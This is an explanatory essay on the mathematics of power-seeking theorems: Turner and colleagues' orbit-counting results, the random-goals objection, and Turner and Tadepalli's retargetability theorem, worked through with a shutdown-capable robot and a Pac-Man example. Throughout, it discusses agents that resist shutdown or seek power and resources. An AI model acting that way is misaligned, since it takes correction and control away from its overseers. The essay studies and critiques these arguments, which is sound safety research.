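# Retargetable decision procedures and the random-goals objection to power-seeking theorems

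## What is the random-goals objection to power-seeking theorems?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how an agent would behave under a wide range of possible goals. They give conditions under which staying switched on and keeping options open serves most of those goals. Before these theorems, Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. If it holds for AI systems, an agent might resist shutdown even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

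Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the best-known power-seeking theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Critics raise the random-goals objection: nobody chooses an AI system's goals at random, so a result about most possible goals may reveal little about the goals that real systems have. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) moved from reward functions to a much wider class of decision-making processes, many of them far from optimal. Judging whether that move answers the objection requires knowing what the 2021 theorem assumed about goals, which is less than its critics and some of its supporters think.

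### A robot with an off state

The 2021 theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards). Such a process has states and actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

Suppose a household robot starts at its charging dock. It can shut down there, which puts it in an off state for good, or enter the kitchen. From the kitchen or the hall, it can stay put or move to the other room, but it can't return to the dock or reach the off state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

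A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. Later rewards count for less because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, collecting 3 at every step gives a discounted total of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30. An optimal policy is one with the highest discounted total.

Now suppose the off state, the kitchen and the hall have the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The dock has reward 0, which doesn't affect the choice because the robot collects it either way. Here are the six arrangements for γ = 0.9, with totals counted from the first step after the dock.

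| Off | Kitchen | Hall | Total if it shuts down | Best total if it stays on | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 19 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 20 | Shut down |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 28 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 30 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 29 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 30 | Stay on |

Four of the six arrangements favour staying on. If the dock's 0 can also be swapped with the other numbers, there are 24 arrangements, and 16 favour staying on. The margin depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.1, crossing the kitchen to reach the hall is no longer worthwhile for the robot in the third row, so the six arrangements split evenly.

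### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given state. The average runs over a probability distribution D of reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over R drawn from D, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R collects starting from state s. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer change the state it is in, and the factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The power of the off state is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the kitchen is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, because from there the robot can settle in whichever room has the higher reward.

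The theorem also needs a way to compare sets of options. Following a policy from a given state produces a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. A state's options are all the records that policies can produce from it. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every record in the second set into a record in the first. The off state has a single record, "off forever". The kitchen's records include "kitchen forever", so the kitchen's options contain a copy of the off state's under a swap of the labels "off" and "kitchen". No swap works in the other direction, because the kitchen has several different records and swapping labels cannot turn them all into the off state's single record.

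That leaves the word "most". A permutation is a relabelling that changes which state receives which reward, and an orbit is everything that permutations can produce from one starting point. The six rows of the table are an orbit, if the dock's reward stays fixed. Turner and colleagues apply the same idea to whole distributions: permute the states in D, and the result is another distribution in D's orbit. A quantity f is then at least as large as a quantity g "for most" distributions when, for every D,

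number of D′ in the orbit of D with f(D′) > g(D′) ≥ number of D′ in the orbit of D with f(D′) < g(D′)

Ties satisfy this definition, so "most" can mean an even split, as with the impatient robot.

They proved that if the options at state s contain a copy of the options at s′, then s has at least as much power as s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate. They also proved that, for most distributions, action a is at least as likely to be optimal as action a′ if the options after a contain a copy of those after a′ and the states that follow each action can be reached only by taking that action.

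We can see why by pairing the robot's reward functions. If shutting down is strictly best under a reward function, swapping the rewards of the off state and the kitchen makes staying on best, because the kitchen now has the reward that the off state had. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours staying on. The functions that favour shutdown therefore cannot outnumber those that favour staying on.

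The paper also has a result that is easier to apply, for agents that care only about average reward in the long run. Their policies tend not to end in any one particular state that leads only back to itself, which is how shutdown is usually modelled. Turner explained the reasoning with Pac-Man in a September 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. If an objective rewards dying to a ghost now, swapping that reward with the one for dying on level 53 produces an objective that favours surviving until then, and the one immediate death can be swapped with many other later endings in the same way.

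### From independent rewards to orbits

The first version of this work, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), did assume random goals, with each state's reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. This assumption makes exact calculations possible. If an agent is patient enough and its worthwhile paths all end in states that loop back to themselves, the share of reward functions that send it to a given group of end states equals that group's share of all end states. With one shutdown state among a hundred end states, shutdown is optimal for 1% of reward functions.

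Turner explained that he included the assumption because, without it, a suitably tailored distribution could make any part of an environment look like the natural destination. Even with the assumption, the shape of the distribution mattered. In one small environment in the 2019 paper, two paths are equally likely to be optimal when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. When the distribution favors high rewards (its cumulative probability is x² instead of x), one path becomes more likely to be optimal, with a probability of about 54% at γ = 0.5.

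Turner also misread the paper's last theorem as showing that agents head for the states with most power. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the mistake, and Turner published a correction at the end of 2019, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. In its example, a school-leaver can go to college, which opens two careers, or to trade school, which opens a third and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more power because all three careers remain available. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is optimal two times in three. An appendix to the 2021 paper has an environment with the same structure, where going to the state with power 3/4 is optimal for a third of reward functions and going to the state with power 2/3 is optimal for the rest. A state can therefore have more power without being optimal for most reward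 functions, and the 2021 paper proves separate results about the two properties.

By 2021 the theorems no longer required rewards to be independent and identically distributed across states. D can be any distribution over reward functions, including one that puts all its weight on a single function. This generality required a different kind of conclusion, which compares counts of distributions within an orbit and does not by itself give a probability. The older setting is a special case. If all states have independent and identically distributed rewards, permuting the states leaves D unchanged, so D is the only member of its orbit and the inequality must hold for D itself.

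"Uniformly random goals" is therefore a common but loose description of the 2021 theorem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises it as a result about "random reward functions". Turner used similar shorthand on AXRP. He agreed that "tend" meant roughly an average over a distribution of goals and spoke of spinning up a random goal, then gave the more exact account in terms of swaps.

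The count can be turned into a probability if the distribution over goals is exchangeable, meaning that it gives a reward function and all its permuted versions the same probability. Goals need not be uniformly distributed or independent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses this symmetry to define "randomly generated" goals and expressly declines to assume uniformity or independence. It adds two lesser conditions, that no region of possible goals has zero probability and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes. To challenge this kind of result, a critic therefore has to claim that real goals are not even roughly exchangeable, rather than just that they are not uniformly distributed.

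### The objection at full strength

The objection is very reasonable. Designers write reward functions for tasks they want done. Training then adjusts the system in response to its behaviour, and developers retrain or discard versions that behave badly in tests. At each of these stages, a goal that favours accepting shutdown can have quite a different chance of being selected from its permuted versions. The designers of the household robot may have assigned the 3 to the off state because they wanted a robot that switches off; they did not pick at random from the six arrangements of 1, 2 and 3.

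The robot example also shows that the objection is compatible with the mathematics. Suppose D puts half its weight on each of the first two rows of the table, so that the dock always gets the 3 and the robot certainly shuts down. The orbit of D has three members: D itself, a distribution in which the kitchen always gets the 3, and one in which the hall always does. The robot certainly stays on under the last two, so the theorem holds, but it doesn't identify which of the three describes the world. If D does, anyone who used the theorem to predict that this robot stays on would be wrong every time.

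The objection targets an inference that people have made. In the abstract of the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) moved from the premise that most goals an agent could have conflict with human goals to the conclusion that the agent "would very probably resist correction". Getting from a count of goals to a probability requires another premise, and the natural candidate is that goals reach real agents through a process that treats an orbit's members more or less alike. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presses the point hardest in recent work, arguing that facts about permuted values reveal little about how an agent with its actual values will behave. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence, accepts that the premise is missing and offers no argument that the goals of real AI agents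 will be anything close to randomly generated.

Turner anticipated the random-goals objection in 2019. Turner's worry was that randomly chosen reward functions produce bad behaviour so regularly that engineers should have a specific reason to trust the one they have in mind. This argument does not assume that engineers would choose an agent's goals at random.

The objection has some merit. The fact that most possible keys do not open a given door is a good reason to doubt a key only if it was cut without looking at the lock. Similarly, counting goals gives a rough idea of how much the choice of goal has to accomplish, but it cannot show whether designers and training accomplish it. The objection does not show that they do, either. A selection process can lean towards power as well as away from it. Turner describes a scenario in which training rewards an agent for staying alive and gathering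 resources because those habits improve its score. The objection does establish that the forecast has to come from facts about the selection process.

### Two complaints that are easy to confuse with it

One limitation is that the 2021 results are about optimal policies, and no trained system finds the best possible policy in a complicated environment. Turner and colleagues give an extreme case in an appendix, where an agent has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions and only one of them leads to each of two particular states. Under the formal definition, the agent has the power to reach those states, but it would almost certainly never find the actions that lead there. They caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. On AXRP, Turner went further and said, partly for this reason, that the paper alone should not significantly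 change anyone's estimate of real-world risk.

Another complaint is that a trained agent may not be trying to maximise reward. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that changes the agent during training, and the finished agent need not pursue reward or represent it in any way. Turner came to think this was the more serious problem, and in May 2023 added a note to an earlier post on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because of its unrealistic picture of what reward functions do.

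The random-goals objection would still apply if either problem were fixed. Even an agent that is perfectly optimal and maximises exactly the reward function its designers wrote has only one reward function. The designers chose that function for a purpose, and they did not choose the others in its orbit.

Turner and Tadepalli directly address the complaint about optimality, since their theorem covers decision procedures that are far from optimal. It is less clear how they address the complaint about random goals. They count parameter settings, which are the inputs that direct a decision procedure towards one outcome or another. A reward function is one example. A person or training process still has to supply the setting, which leaves open whether a tendency shared by most settings is a better guide to real agents than one shared by most goals.

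## What does it mean for a decision procedure to be retargetable?

A decision procedure is any rule, planner or training process that takes a parameter setting and yields probabilities of outcomes. Roughly, it is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the values in its parameter setting redirects it from the first set to the second. Turner and Tadepalli proved that if the redirection is regular enough, at least as many settings lead to the new set as to the old one, and sometimes many times as many. The proof is a short counting argument, so the result depends almost entirely on what "regular enough" means.

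### Pac-Man and six utility functions

In the video game Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze full of ghosts. Turner and Tadepalli reduce the game to one decision with three possible outcomes. Going left gets the player killed immediately by a ghost, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Let A = {ghost} and B = {cherry, apple}. For an agent with parameter setting θ, p(A | θ) and p(B | θ) are the probabilities that it ends up with an outcome in A and in B, respectively.

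The easiest agent to analyse always picks the outcome with the highest utility. Its parameter setting is its utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Suppose the ghost has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Permuting these numbers among the outcomes produces six utility functions, which together form an orbit.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | How it arises | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
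| 10 | 5 | 0 | Starting point | Ghost (A) |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Swap ghost and cherry in 10, 5, 0 | Cherry (B) |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Swap ghost and apple in 10, 5, 0 | Apple (B) |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Swap cherry and apple in 10, 5, 0 | Ghost (A) |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Swap ghost and cherry in 10, 0, 5 | Cherry (B) |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Swap ghost and apple in 10, 0, 5 | Apple (B) |

Four of the six utility functions favour B and two favour A. Any three different numbers would give the same split, because the ghost gets the highest number in two of the six arrangements.

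Extending the pairing used for the household robot gives the same result. A utility function is fatal if it leads Pac-Man to the ghost. In the fatal function 10, 5, 0, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes Pac-Man go for the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes him go for the apple. The same two swaps work on the other fatal function, 10, 0, 5, and the four resulting functions are all different, so each fatal function has two harmless partners of its own. Turner and Tadepalli generalise this pairing because it can work even for procedures whose choices nobody can calculate one by one.

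### One permutation for every setting

Let Θ be the set of parameter settings under consideration, and write φ·θ for the setting that results from applying the permutation φ to θ. In Turner and Tadepalli's Definition 3.3, a procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if

there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ in Θ with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

The utility maximiser satisfies this when φ swaps the values of the ghost and the cherry. If the ghost has the highest utility before the swap, the cherry has it afterwards.

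The definition requires one permutation that works for every setting that favours A, not a separate permutation for each. Suppose an odd procedure picks the ghost under four of the six utility functions and a fruit under the other two. We can turn any of the four fatal functions into either harmless one by rearranging its values, so in a loose sense we can always redirect this agent. Yet most of the functions still lead to death. The procedure fails the definition because a permutation never sends two functions to the same one, so no single permutation can turn all four fatal functions into the two harmless ones.

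For the same reason, retargetability can hold in one direction and not the other. The utility maximiser is not retargetable from B back to A. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes 5, 10, 0 fatal, but it turns 0, 5, 10 into 5, 0, 10, under which the agent still goes for the apple. No other permutation can make all four harmless functions fatal either, since only two functions are fatal.

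### Several permutations at once

A single permutation shows only that at least as many settings favour B as favour A. Turner and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that larger differences in options produce larger majorities. For example, if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, they expected it to be better under at least 500 times as many reward functions. To prove such results, Turner and Tadepalli needed a definition that keeps track of several permutations.

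Under Definition 3.5, a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each θ in Θ, we can choose n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every A-favouring setting θᴬ in the orbit of θ.

1. Flipping. Each permutation reverses the choice: p(A | φᵢ·θᴬ) < p(B | φᵢ·θᴬ).
2. Staying allowed. Each permuted setting φᵢ·θᴬ is still in Θ.
3. Distinctness. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points: if i ≠ j, then φᵢ·θᴬ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ for every θ′ in the orbit that favours A.

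Simple retargetability is a case of this with n = 1, where the one permutation does the flipping. The permuted settings stay allowed because Definition 3.3 assumes that Θ contains every permuted version of its members. Distinctness holds automatically because there is no second permutation.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.6 is that if a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In symbols, for every θ in Θ,

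number of θ′ in the orbit of θ with p(B | θ′) > p(A | θ′) ≥ n × number of θ′ in the orbit of θ with p(B | θ′) < p(A | θ′)

Only members of the orbit that belong to Θ count. This inequality is what Turner and Tadepalli mean by an orbit-level tendency.

To prove it, we take an arbitrary orbit. There are only d! ways to permute d items, so the orbit is finite even if Θ is infinite. Let O_A be the allowed settings in the orbit that favour A, and let O_B be those that favour B. Applying each of the permutations φ₁, …, φₙ to every member of O_A gives n sets of results, φ₁·O_A, …, φₙ·O_A.

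1. Each of these sets lies inside O_B. Permuting a setting never takes it out of its orbit, the "staying allowed" condition keeps it in Θ, and the flipping condition makes it favour B.
2. Each set has exactly as many members as O_A. Every permutation has an inverse that undoes it, so two different settings can't turn into the same one.
3. No two of the sets overlap, by the distinctness condition.
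4. O_B therefore contains n separate sets that are each the size of O_A:

|O_B| ≥ |φ₁·O_A| + … + |φₙ·O_A| = n × |O_A|

Since we could have picked any orbit, the inequality holds in all of them.

In the Pac-Man example, O_A contains the two fatal functions, 10, 5, 0 and 10, 0, 5. Swapping ghost and cherry sends them to 5, 10, 0 and 0, 10, 5. Swapping ghost and apple sends them to 0, 5, 10 and 5, 0, 10. The two pairs don't overlap and both lie in O_B, so O_B has at least 2 × 2 = 4 members, and here it has exactly four.

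Settings under which A and B are equally likely belong to neither O_A nor O_B. For instance, if all three outcomes have the same utility, the orbit has a single member, which is in neither set, so the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 2 × 0.

### What goes wrong without each condition

The proof uses each condition once, and small changes to the Pac-Man example show what happens when one of them fails.

Suppose an agent has never discovered the apple and compares only the ghost and the cherry. Swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry still flips every fatal choice, but swapping those of the ghost and the apple doesn't always. If the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 0 and the apple 5, the second swap lowers the ghost to 5, which still beats the cherry. B still contains two fruits, but only the swap with the cherry is guaranteed to flip a fatal choice, so harmless utility functions no longer outnumber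 fatal ones, and there are three of each.

The "staying allowed" condition fails when designers would never choose some of the permuted settings. If they would always give the apple the lowest value, Θ contains only 10, 5, 0 and 5, 10, 0, and the count is one to one. If they would always give death the highest value, Θ contains only the two fatal functions. Both swaps then produce functions outside Θ, and the count is two to zero in favor of death.

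Knowledge about likely goals can enter the theorem through this condition. In the dissertation, Turner acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and he presented the new results as covering cases where only some reward functions are plausible. This improves on counting every conceivable goal, but the condition can only include or exclude a setting, not weight it by how likely it is. Within Θ, a setting that designers would choose 99 times in 100 counts the same as one they would hardly ever choose.

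Without distinctness, anyone could inflate n by repeating the same permutation. Listing the swap of ghost and cherry a hundred times would make the utility maximiser 100-retargetable, though the majority is only two to one. Different permutations can also produce the same utility functions, as in an example from Turner and Tadepalli's appendix, translated here into the numbers used above. The procedure picks the ghost under (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), and it picks a fruit under the other three utility functions. Swapping ghost and cherry turns each function that leads to the ghost into one that leads to a fruit, and so does swapping ghost and apple. But both swaps produce the same three functions, so the count is only three to three.

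The conditions are sufficient for a majority but not necessary. For example, a procedure could pick the ghost only under (10, 5, 0) and (0, 10, 5). Four settings would then favour B and two would favour A, just as with the utility maximiser. But any two permutations that flip both fatal functions produce at least one function in common, so this procedure is not 2-retargetable. If a real system were shown to fail the conditions, the theorem would therefore no longer support a majority for that system, but there could still be one.

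### Procedures that ignore their parameter

The standard example of a procedure that is not retargetable is one that always picks A. This agent goes to the ghost whatever its utility function is, so permuting the utility function never changes its choice. It dies under all six utility functions, and the theorem's conclusion would be false for it, even though it faces the same one ghost and two fruits as the utility maximiser. A tendency therefore depends on how the agent decides as well as on the number of outcomes in each set.

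In an imaginary dialogue in Turner's dissertation, Alice and Bob discuss an agent that draws a card from one of two boxes. Box A holds one card and box B holds two. Alice expects most parameter settings to lead to box B. Bob objects that the agent could ignore its parameter and always take the card in box A. Alice agrees but replies that interesting agents don't ignore their parameters. If she trains an agent to play Pac-Man, for example, she says the reward function affects what it learns.

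Her reply is reasonable and rules out the procedure that always picks A, but a parameter can affect an agent's choices without making the agent retargetable. For example, the odd procedure that chose death under four of the six utility functions was also sensitive to its parameter. Alice needs the stronger claim that whenever the parameter leads to A, the same rearrangement of values would have led to B.

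A decision procedure can ignore its parameter and still count as retargetable if it already favours B. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random. It ends up with a fruit two times in three under every utility function, so no setting favours A. The conditions for retargetability apply only to settings that favour A, so the random agent meets them trivially and is n-retargetable for every n, even though nobody can steer it. The term "retargetable" is therefore slightly misleading, since it covers procedures that already favour B as well as those we can redirect from A to B.

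The random agent also shows that n does not measure how likely B is. Even if we set n to a million, the agent dies in one game out of three. The theorem is about how many settings make B more likely than A, not how much more likely they make it. Suppose another agent always goes for the ghost under the two fatal utility functions, but under the other four it chooses fruit 51% of the time and the ghost 49%. This agent is 2-retargetable, yet if we chose its utility function uniformly at random from these six, it would die in about two games out of three.

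### Where the idea came from

The term "retargetability" comes from Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. A team of people building a house is one example. If somebody knocks down a wall overnight, the team rebuilds it, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint.

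Flint calls an optimising system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimising system. If a robot moves a vase to a particular spot, for example, changing a few entries in its memory is enough to make it move the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not retargetable, because generally no tiny change will make it roll to another destination. Flint places a tree in between, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require changing the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

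Turner adopted the term in November 2021 in an online post about satisficers, which are agents that settle for any option above some threshold. Until that summer, Turner had thought the arguments about power-seeking required optimal decisions. The post replaced optimality with retargetability, meaning that someone could redirect the agent by changing a single parameter of the procedure that selects its behaviour. It also dropped the requirement that this change be microscopic.

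Turner and Tadepalli's formal definition of 2022 differs from Flint's. Flint asks whether some small change would give a system a new target. Turner and Tadepalli require a permutation that flips every A-favouring setting in an orbit, and they don't require the procedure to optimise anything. The vase robot meets Flint's definition because one edit redirects it, but whether it meets theirs depends on what it does under all the other settings in the orbit. The agent that picks outcomes at random meets their definition but not Flint's, because it has no target to change. Evidence that a system is easy to redirect in the everyday sense therefore doesn't establish that the theorem applies to it.

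### Checking the conditions

The conditions are easy to check with three outcomes. Distinctness holds for the utility maximiser because the cherry has the highest utility after one swap and the apple has the highest after the other, so the two swaps must produce different functions.

For other procedures, Turner and Tadepalli prove a lemma that replaces the direct check with conditions that are often easier to verify. Two of these conditions matter most in the Pac-Man case. First, when the ghost and a fruit swap values, the fruit must become at least as likely as the ghost was before. Second, under any setting that favours fruit, swapping the values of the ghost and one fruit must not make the other fruit less likely.

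Suppose, for contradiction, that swapping ghost and cherry in one fatal setting, θ′, gives the same result as swapping ghost and apple in another, θ″. Under this shared result, the apple is at least as likely as the ghost was under θ″. Undoing the swap of ghost and cherry leads back to θ′ and does not make the apple less likely. Since θ′ is fatal, the ghost is more likely than the apple there, so the ghost is more likely under θ′ than under θ″. The same reasoning with the roles reversed shows that the ghost is more likely under θ″ than under θ′. This is a contradiction, so the two swaps never give the same result.

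The appendix example with three fatal functions violates the condition about the other fruit. Swapping ghost and cherry in 5, 10, 0 lowers the procedure's score for the apple from 2 to 0, although the apple's value has not changed.

Larger problems take much more effort. Turner and Tadepalli report that their proofs for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, run to several pages. They hoped that further lemmas would make such proofs quicker in situations closer to the real world. Nobody can write down p(B | θ) for a process that trains an agent by reinforcement learning, so any argument that it is retargetable has to rest on the structure of the process. If the argument succeeds, we learn what most settings do without computing the result for any of them. But an argument about structure can go wrong where a calculation would not, and the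 theorem's conclusion is only as reliable as the argument that its conditions hold.

### From larger sets to power

The theorem is not stated in terms of power, and it does not require B to be larger than A. Turner and Tadepalli note that they often interpret A and B as events with probabilities, but that their results don't depend on this. In one of their examples, an agent's parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent picks the ghost (A) if the number is 1 and a fruit (B) otherwise. The agent is 5-retargetable from A to B because swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes its choice from the ghost to a fruit. Parameter values that lead to a fruit outnumber those that lead to the ghost five to one, though there are only two fruits and one ghost.

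Suppose instead that the agent picks a fruit if the number is 1 and the ghost otherwise. Now the agent is 5-retargetable from fruit to ghost, and the same theorem gives a five-to-one tendency towards immediate death, even though there are still more fruits than ghosts.

The size of a set matters only given a further fact about how the agent decides. When decisions depend on how much reward each outcome carries, Turner and Tadepalli offer a rule of thumb that a proportionally larger set B makes the procedure proportionally more retargetable towards B. They prove results of this kind for a broad family of such procedures. These results connect the number of options to the number of parameter settings, which the theorem alone does not do.

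Turner and Tadepalli describe heading for the larger set as "intuitively" power-seeking, because the agent keeps more options open. The description fits Pac-Man well, since he can reach a fruit only by staying alive and has no choices left once he is dead. But it is an interpretation of what B contains, and it needs a new defence for each choice of A and B. They also keep the formal definition of power from 2021 and observe that states with high power generally give access to larger sets of outcomes. That is usually true, but the earlier school-leaver example shows that the options most goals favour need not be the ones with the most power.

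Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the process that trains an agent, and power-seeking to the agent it produces. When they write that retargetable decision-makers "tend to" seek power, they mean a tendency across all the agents the process would produce under different settings, not a disposition inside any one of them. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, likewise reads "tends to" as referring to orbits of objectives and establishing nothing about a particular agent. For example, an agent trained with the utilities 10, 5, 0 will go straight to the ghost, no matter how many of the other arrangements would have kept it alive.

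## Which kinds of decision-making are retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli show in an appendix that any procedure that chooses between options only by their expected utility is retargetable towards larger sets of options, for a precise sense of "larger". This covers agents that maximise utility, settle for an option that is good enough, choose partly at random, or even minimise utility.

### Options as lotteries

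An outcome lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. If we list Pac-Man's outcomes in the order ghost, cherry, apple, then going left is the lottery (1, 0, 0), and going right and tossing a coin to choose a fruit is (0, ½, ½). A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. If the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the coin toss is worth 2.5. Let C be the set of all lotteries that the agent can bring about, and let A and B be two subsets of C.

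B contains n copies of A if there are permutations φ₁, …, φₙ, each of which only swaps pairs of outcomes, such that

φᵢ·A = Bᵢ, where Bᵢ is a subset of B, and φᵢ·Bⱼ = Bⱼ whenever i ≠ j

Each permutation turns A into a part of B and leaves the other copies unchanged. In Pac-Man, the set of two fruits contains two copies of {ghost}, because the two swaps used earlier each turn {ghost} into one fruit and leave the other fruit unchanged. Each permutation must also leave C as a whole unchanged, so that the agent has the same options before and after the permutation.

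It isn't enough for B to have more members than A. Suppose going right offers only two gambles, either a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, or the reverse. B still has two members and A has one, but no relabelling turns certain death into a gamble, so B contains no copy of A. Suppose also that the three outcomes have utilities 10, 8 and 0, in any order. A maximiser goes to the ghost when the ghost is worth 10, and also when it is worth 8, because the better gamble is then worth only 7, so four of the six utility functions favour the smaller set.

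### Six procedures and their choices

Proposition A.11 lists decision procedures that have an n-to-one orbit-level tendency towards B when B contains n copies of A, with a utility function as the parameter setting. The table applies six of these procedures to Pac-Man, assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost and the two fruits in every possible order. Swapping the fruits' utilities doesn't change the chance of death under any of the six procedures. That chance therefore depends only on the ghost's utility, so each of the last three columns covers two of the six utility functions.

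| Procedure | How it chooses | Chance of death if ghost is worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Takes the best option | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimiser | Takes the worst option | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational agent | Favours better options exponentially (temperature 1) | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Best-of-k sampler | Draws k options at random and takes the best (k = 2) | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
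| Satisficer | Picks at random among options worth at least a threshold (3) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quantiliser | Picks at random from the top fraction of options (one half) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

The Boltzmann-rational agent picks each option with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's expected utility and T is a temperature. At T = 1, the weights are e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 for the best outcome, e⁵ ≈ 148 for the middle one and e⁰ = 1 for the worst. Dividing by their total of about 22,176 gives probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. A higher temperature makes the agent less selective. At T = 10, the probabilities are roughly 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The count of utility functions is still four to two, because the agent remains slightly more likely to die than survive when the ghost is worth 10.

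Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over options and samples from the part of it with the highest expected utility. The proposition covers quantilisers with a uniform base distribution, which makes all options equally likely. In the table, the top half of this distribution consists of the best outcome's full share and half of the second-best outcome's share.

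In every row, death is more likely than fruit in at most one of the three columns. The satisficer never favours death, though it makes death and fruit equally likely under four of the six utility functions.

### Why one theorem covers them all

Theorem A.13 replaces the list with a general condition. A procedure qualifies if the probability that it picks from a set depends only on the expected utilities of the options in that set and in the full menu, and on how many options there are. It need not prefer high utility to low. For example, an agent that always takes the second-best outcome qualifies, and it dies only under the two utility functions that give the ghost a utility of 5. Turner's November 2021 post on satisficers adds agents that accept only plans with an expected utility of exactly 1, and agents that grade plans by how close they come to some threshold. Mixtures also qualify,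 such as an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to act as a satisficer or a Boltzmann-rational agent.

The proof needs only two properties of such procedures.

1. Indifference to labels. If we relabel the outcomes and move their utilities along with them, every option keeps its expected utility, so the agent's choice probabilities move with the labels. If the agent picked the ghost with probability 0.9 and we swap the values of ghost and cherry, it now picks the cherry with probability 0.9.
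2. Larger sets are never less likely. The agent is at least as likely to pick something from a set as from any subset of it. This is true of all probabilities.

Suppose the agent favours A under the utility function u, and let φ be the permutation that turns A into its copy B₁. Then

p(B | φ·u) ≥ p(B₁ | φ·u) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(B₁ | u) = p(A | φ·u)

Both ≥ signs come from the second property, because B₁ is part of B. Both equalities come from indifference to labels. The > sign is our assumption that the agent favours A under u. Together, these steps imply that B is more likely than A under φ·u, so the permutation has reversed which one the agent favours.

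Distinctness also follows because these procedures are indifferent to labels. Swapping ghost and cherry leaves the probability of the apple unchanged, so the procedures meet the lemma's condition about the other fruit, which the earlier counterexample violated. The theorem allows every utility function, so every permuted function is in Θ.

The argument would still work if the first and last equalities were both replaced with "at least as large as". A procedure can therefore have some built-in preference for B and still show the tendency, though a built-in preference for A can prevent it.

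### What to make of the minimiser

An agent that tries to minimize utility avoids death under as many utility functions as an agent that tries to maximize it.

Turner takes this as a sign that the tendency to seek power is robust. A natural proposal for making AI safer is to have it optimise less hard, for instance by accepting any plan that makes at least 100 paperclips instead of looking for the plan that makes the most. Turner replies that most of the outcomes open to a capable AI may require it to gain power first. If so, an agent that picks at random among the acceptable outcomes will usually gain power too. This is a good reason not to rely on weaker optimisation alone.

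The other reading is that the tendency comes from the sizes of the sets and has little to do with instrumental reasoning, which is choosing means because they serve an end. An agent that minimises u is an ordinary goal-directed agent that maximises −u, so the minimiser is weaker evidence for this reading than it looks. Agents that take the second-best option or choose an outcome at random are better evidence, because keeping options open does not help them get what they value most.

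The table supports the second reading in another way. The three chances of death in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding. If we chose one of the six utility functions at random, every agent in the table would therefore die one time in three, which is the ghost's share of the outcomes. This average doesn't depend on how well the agent pursues its goal.

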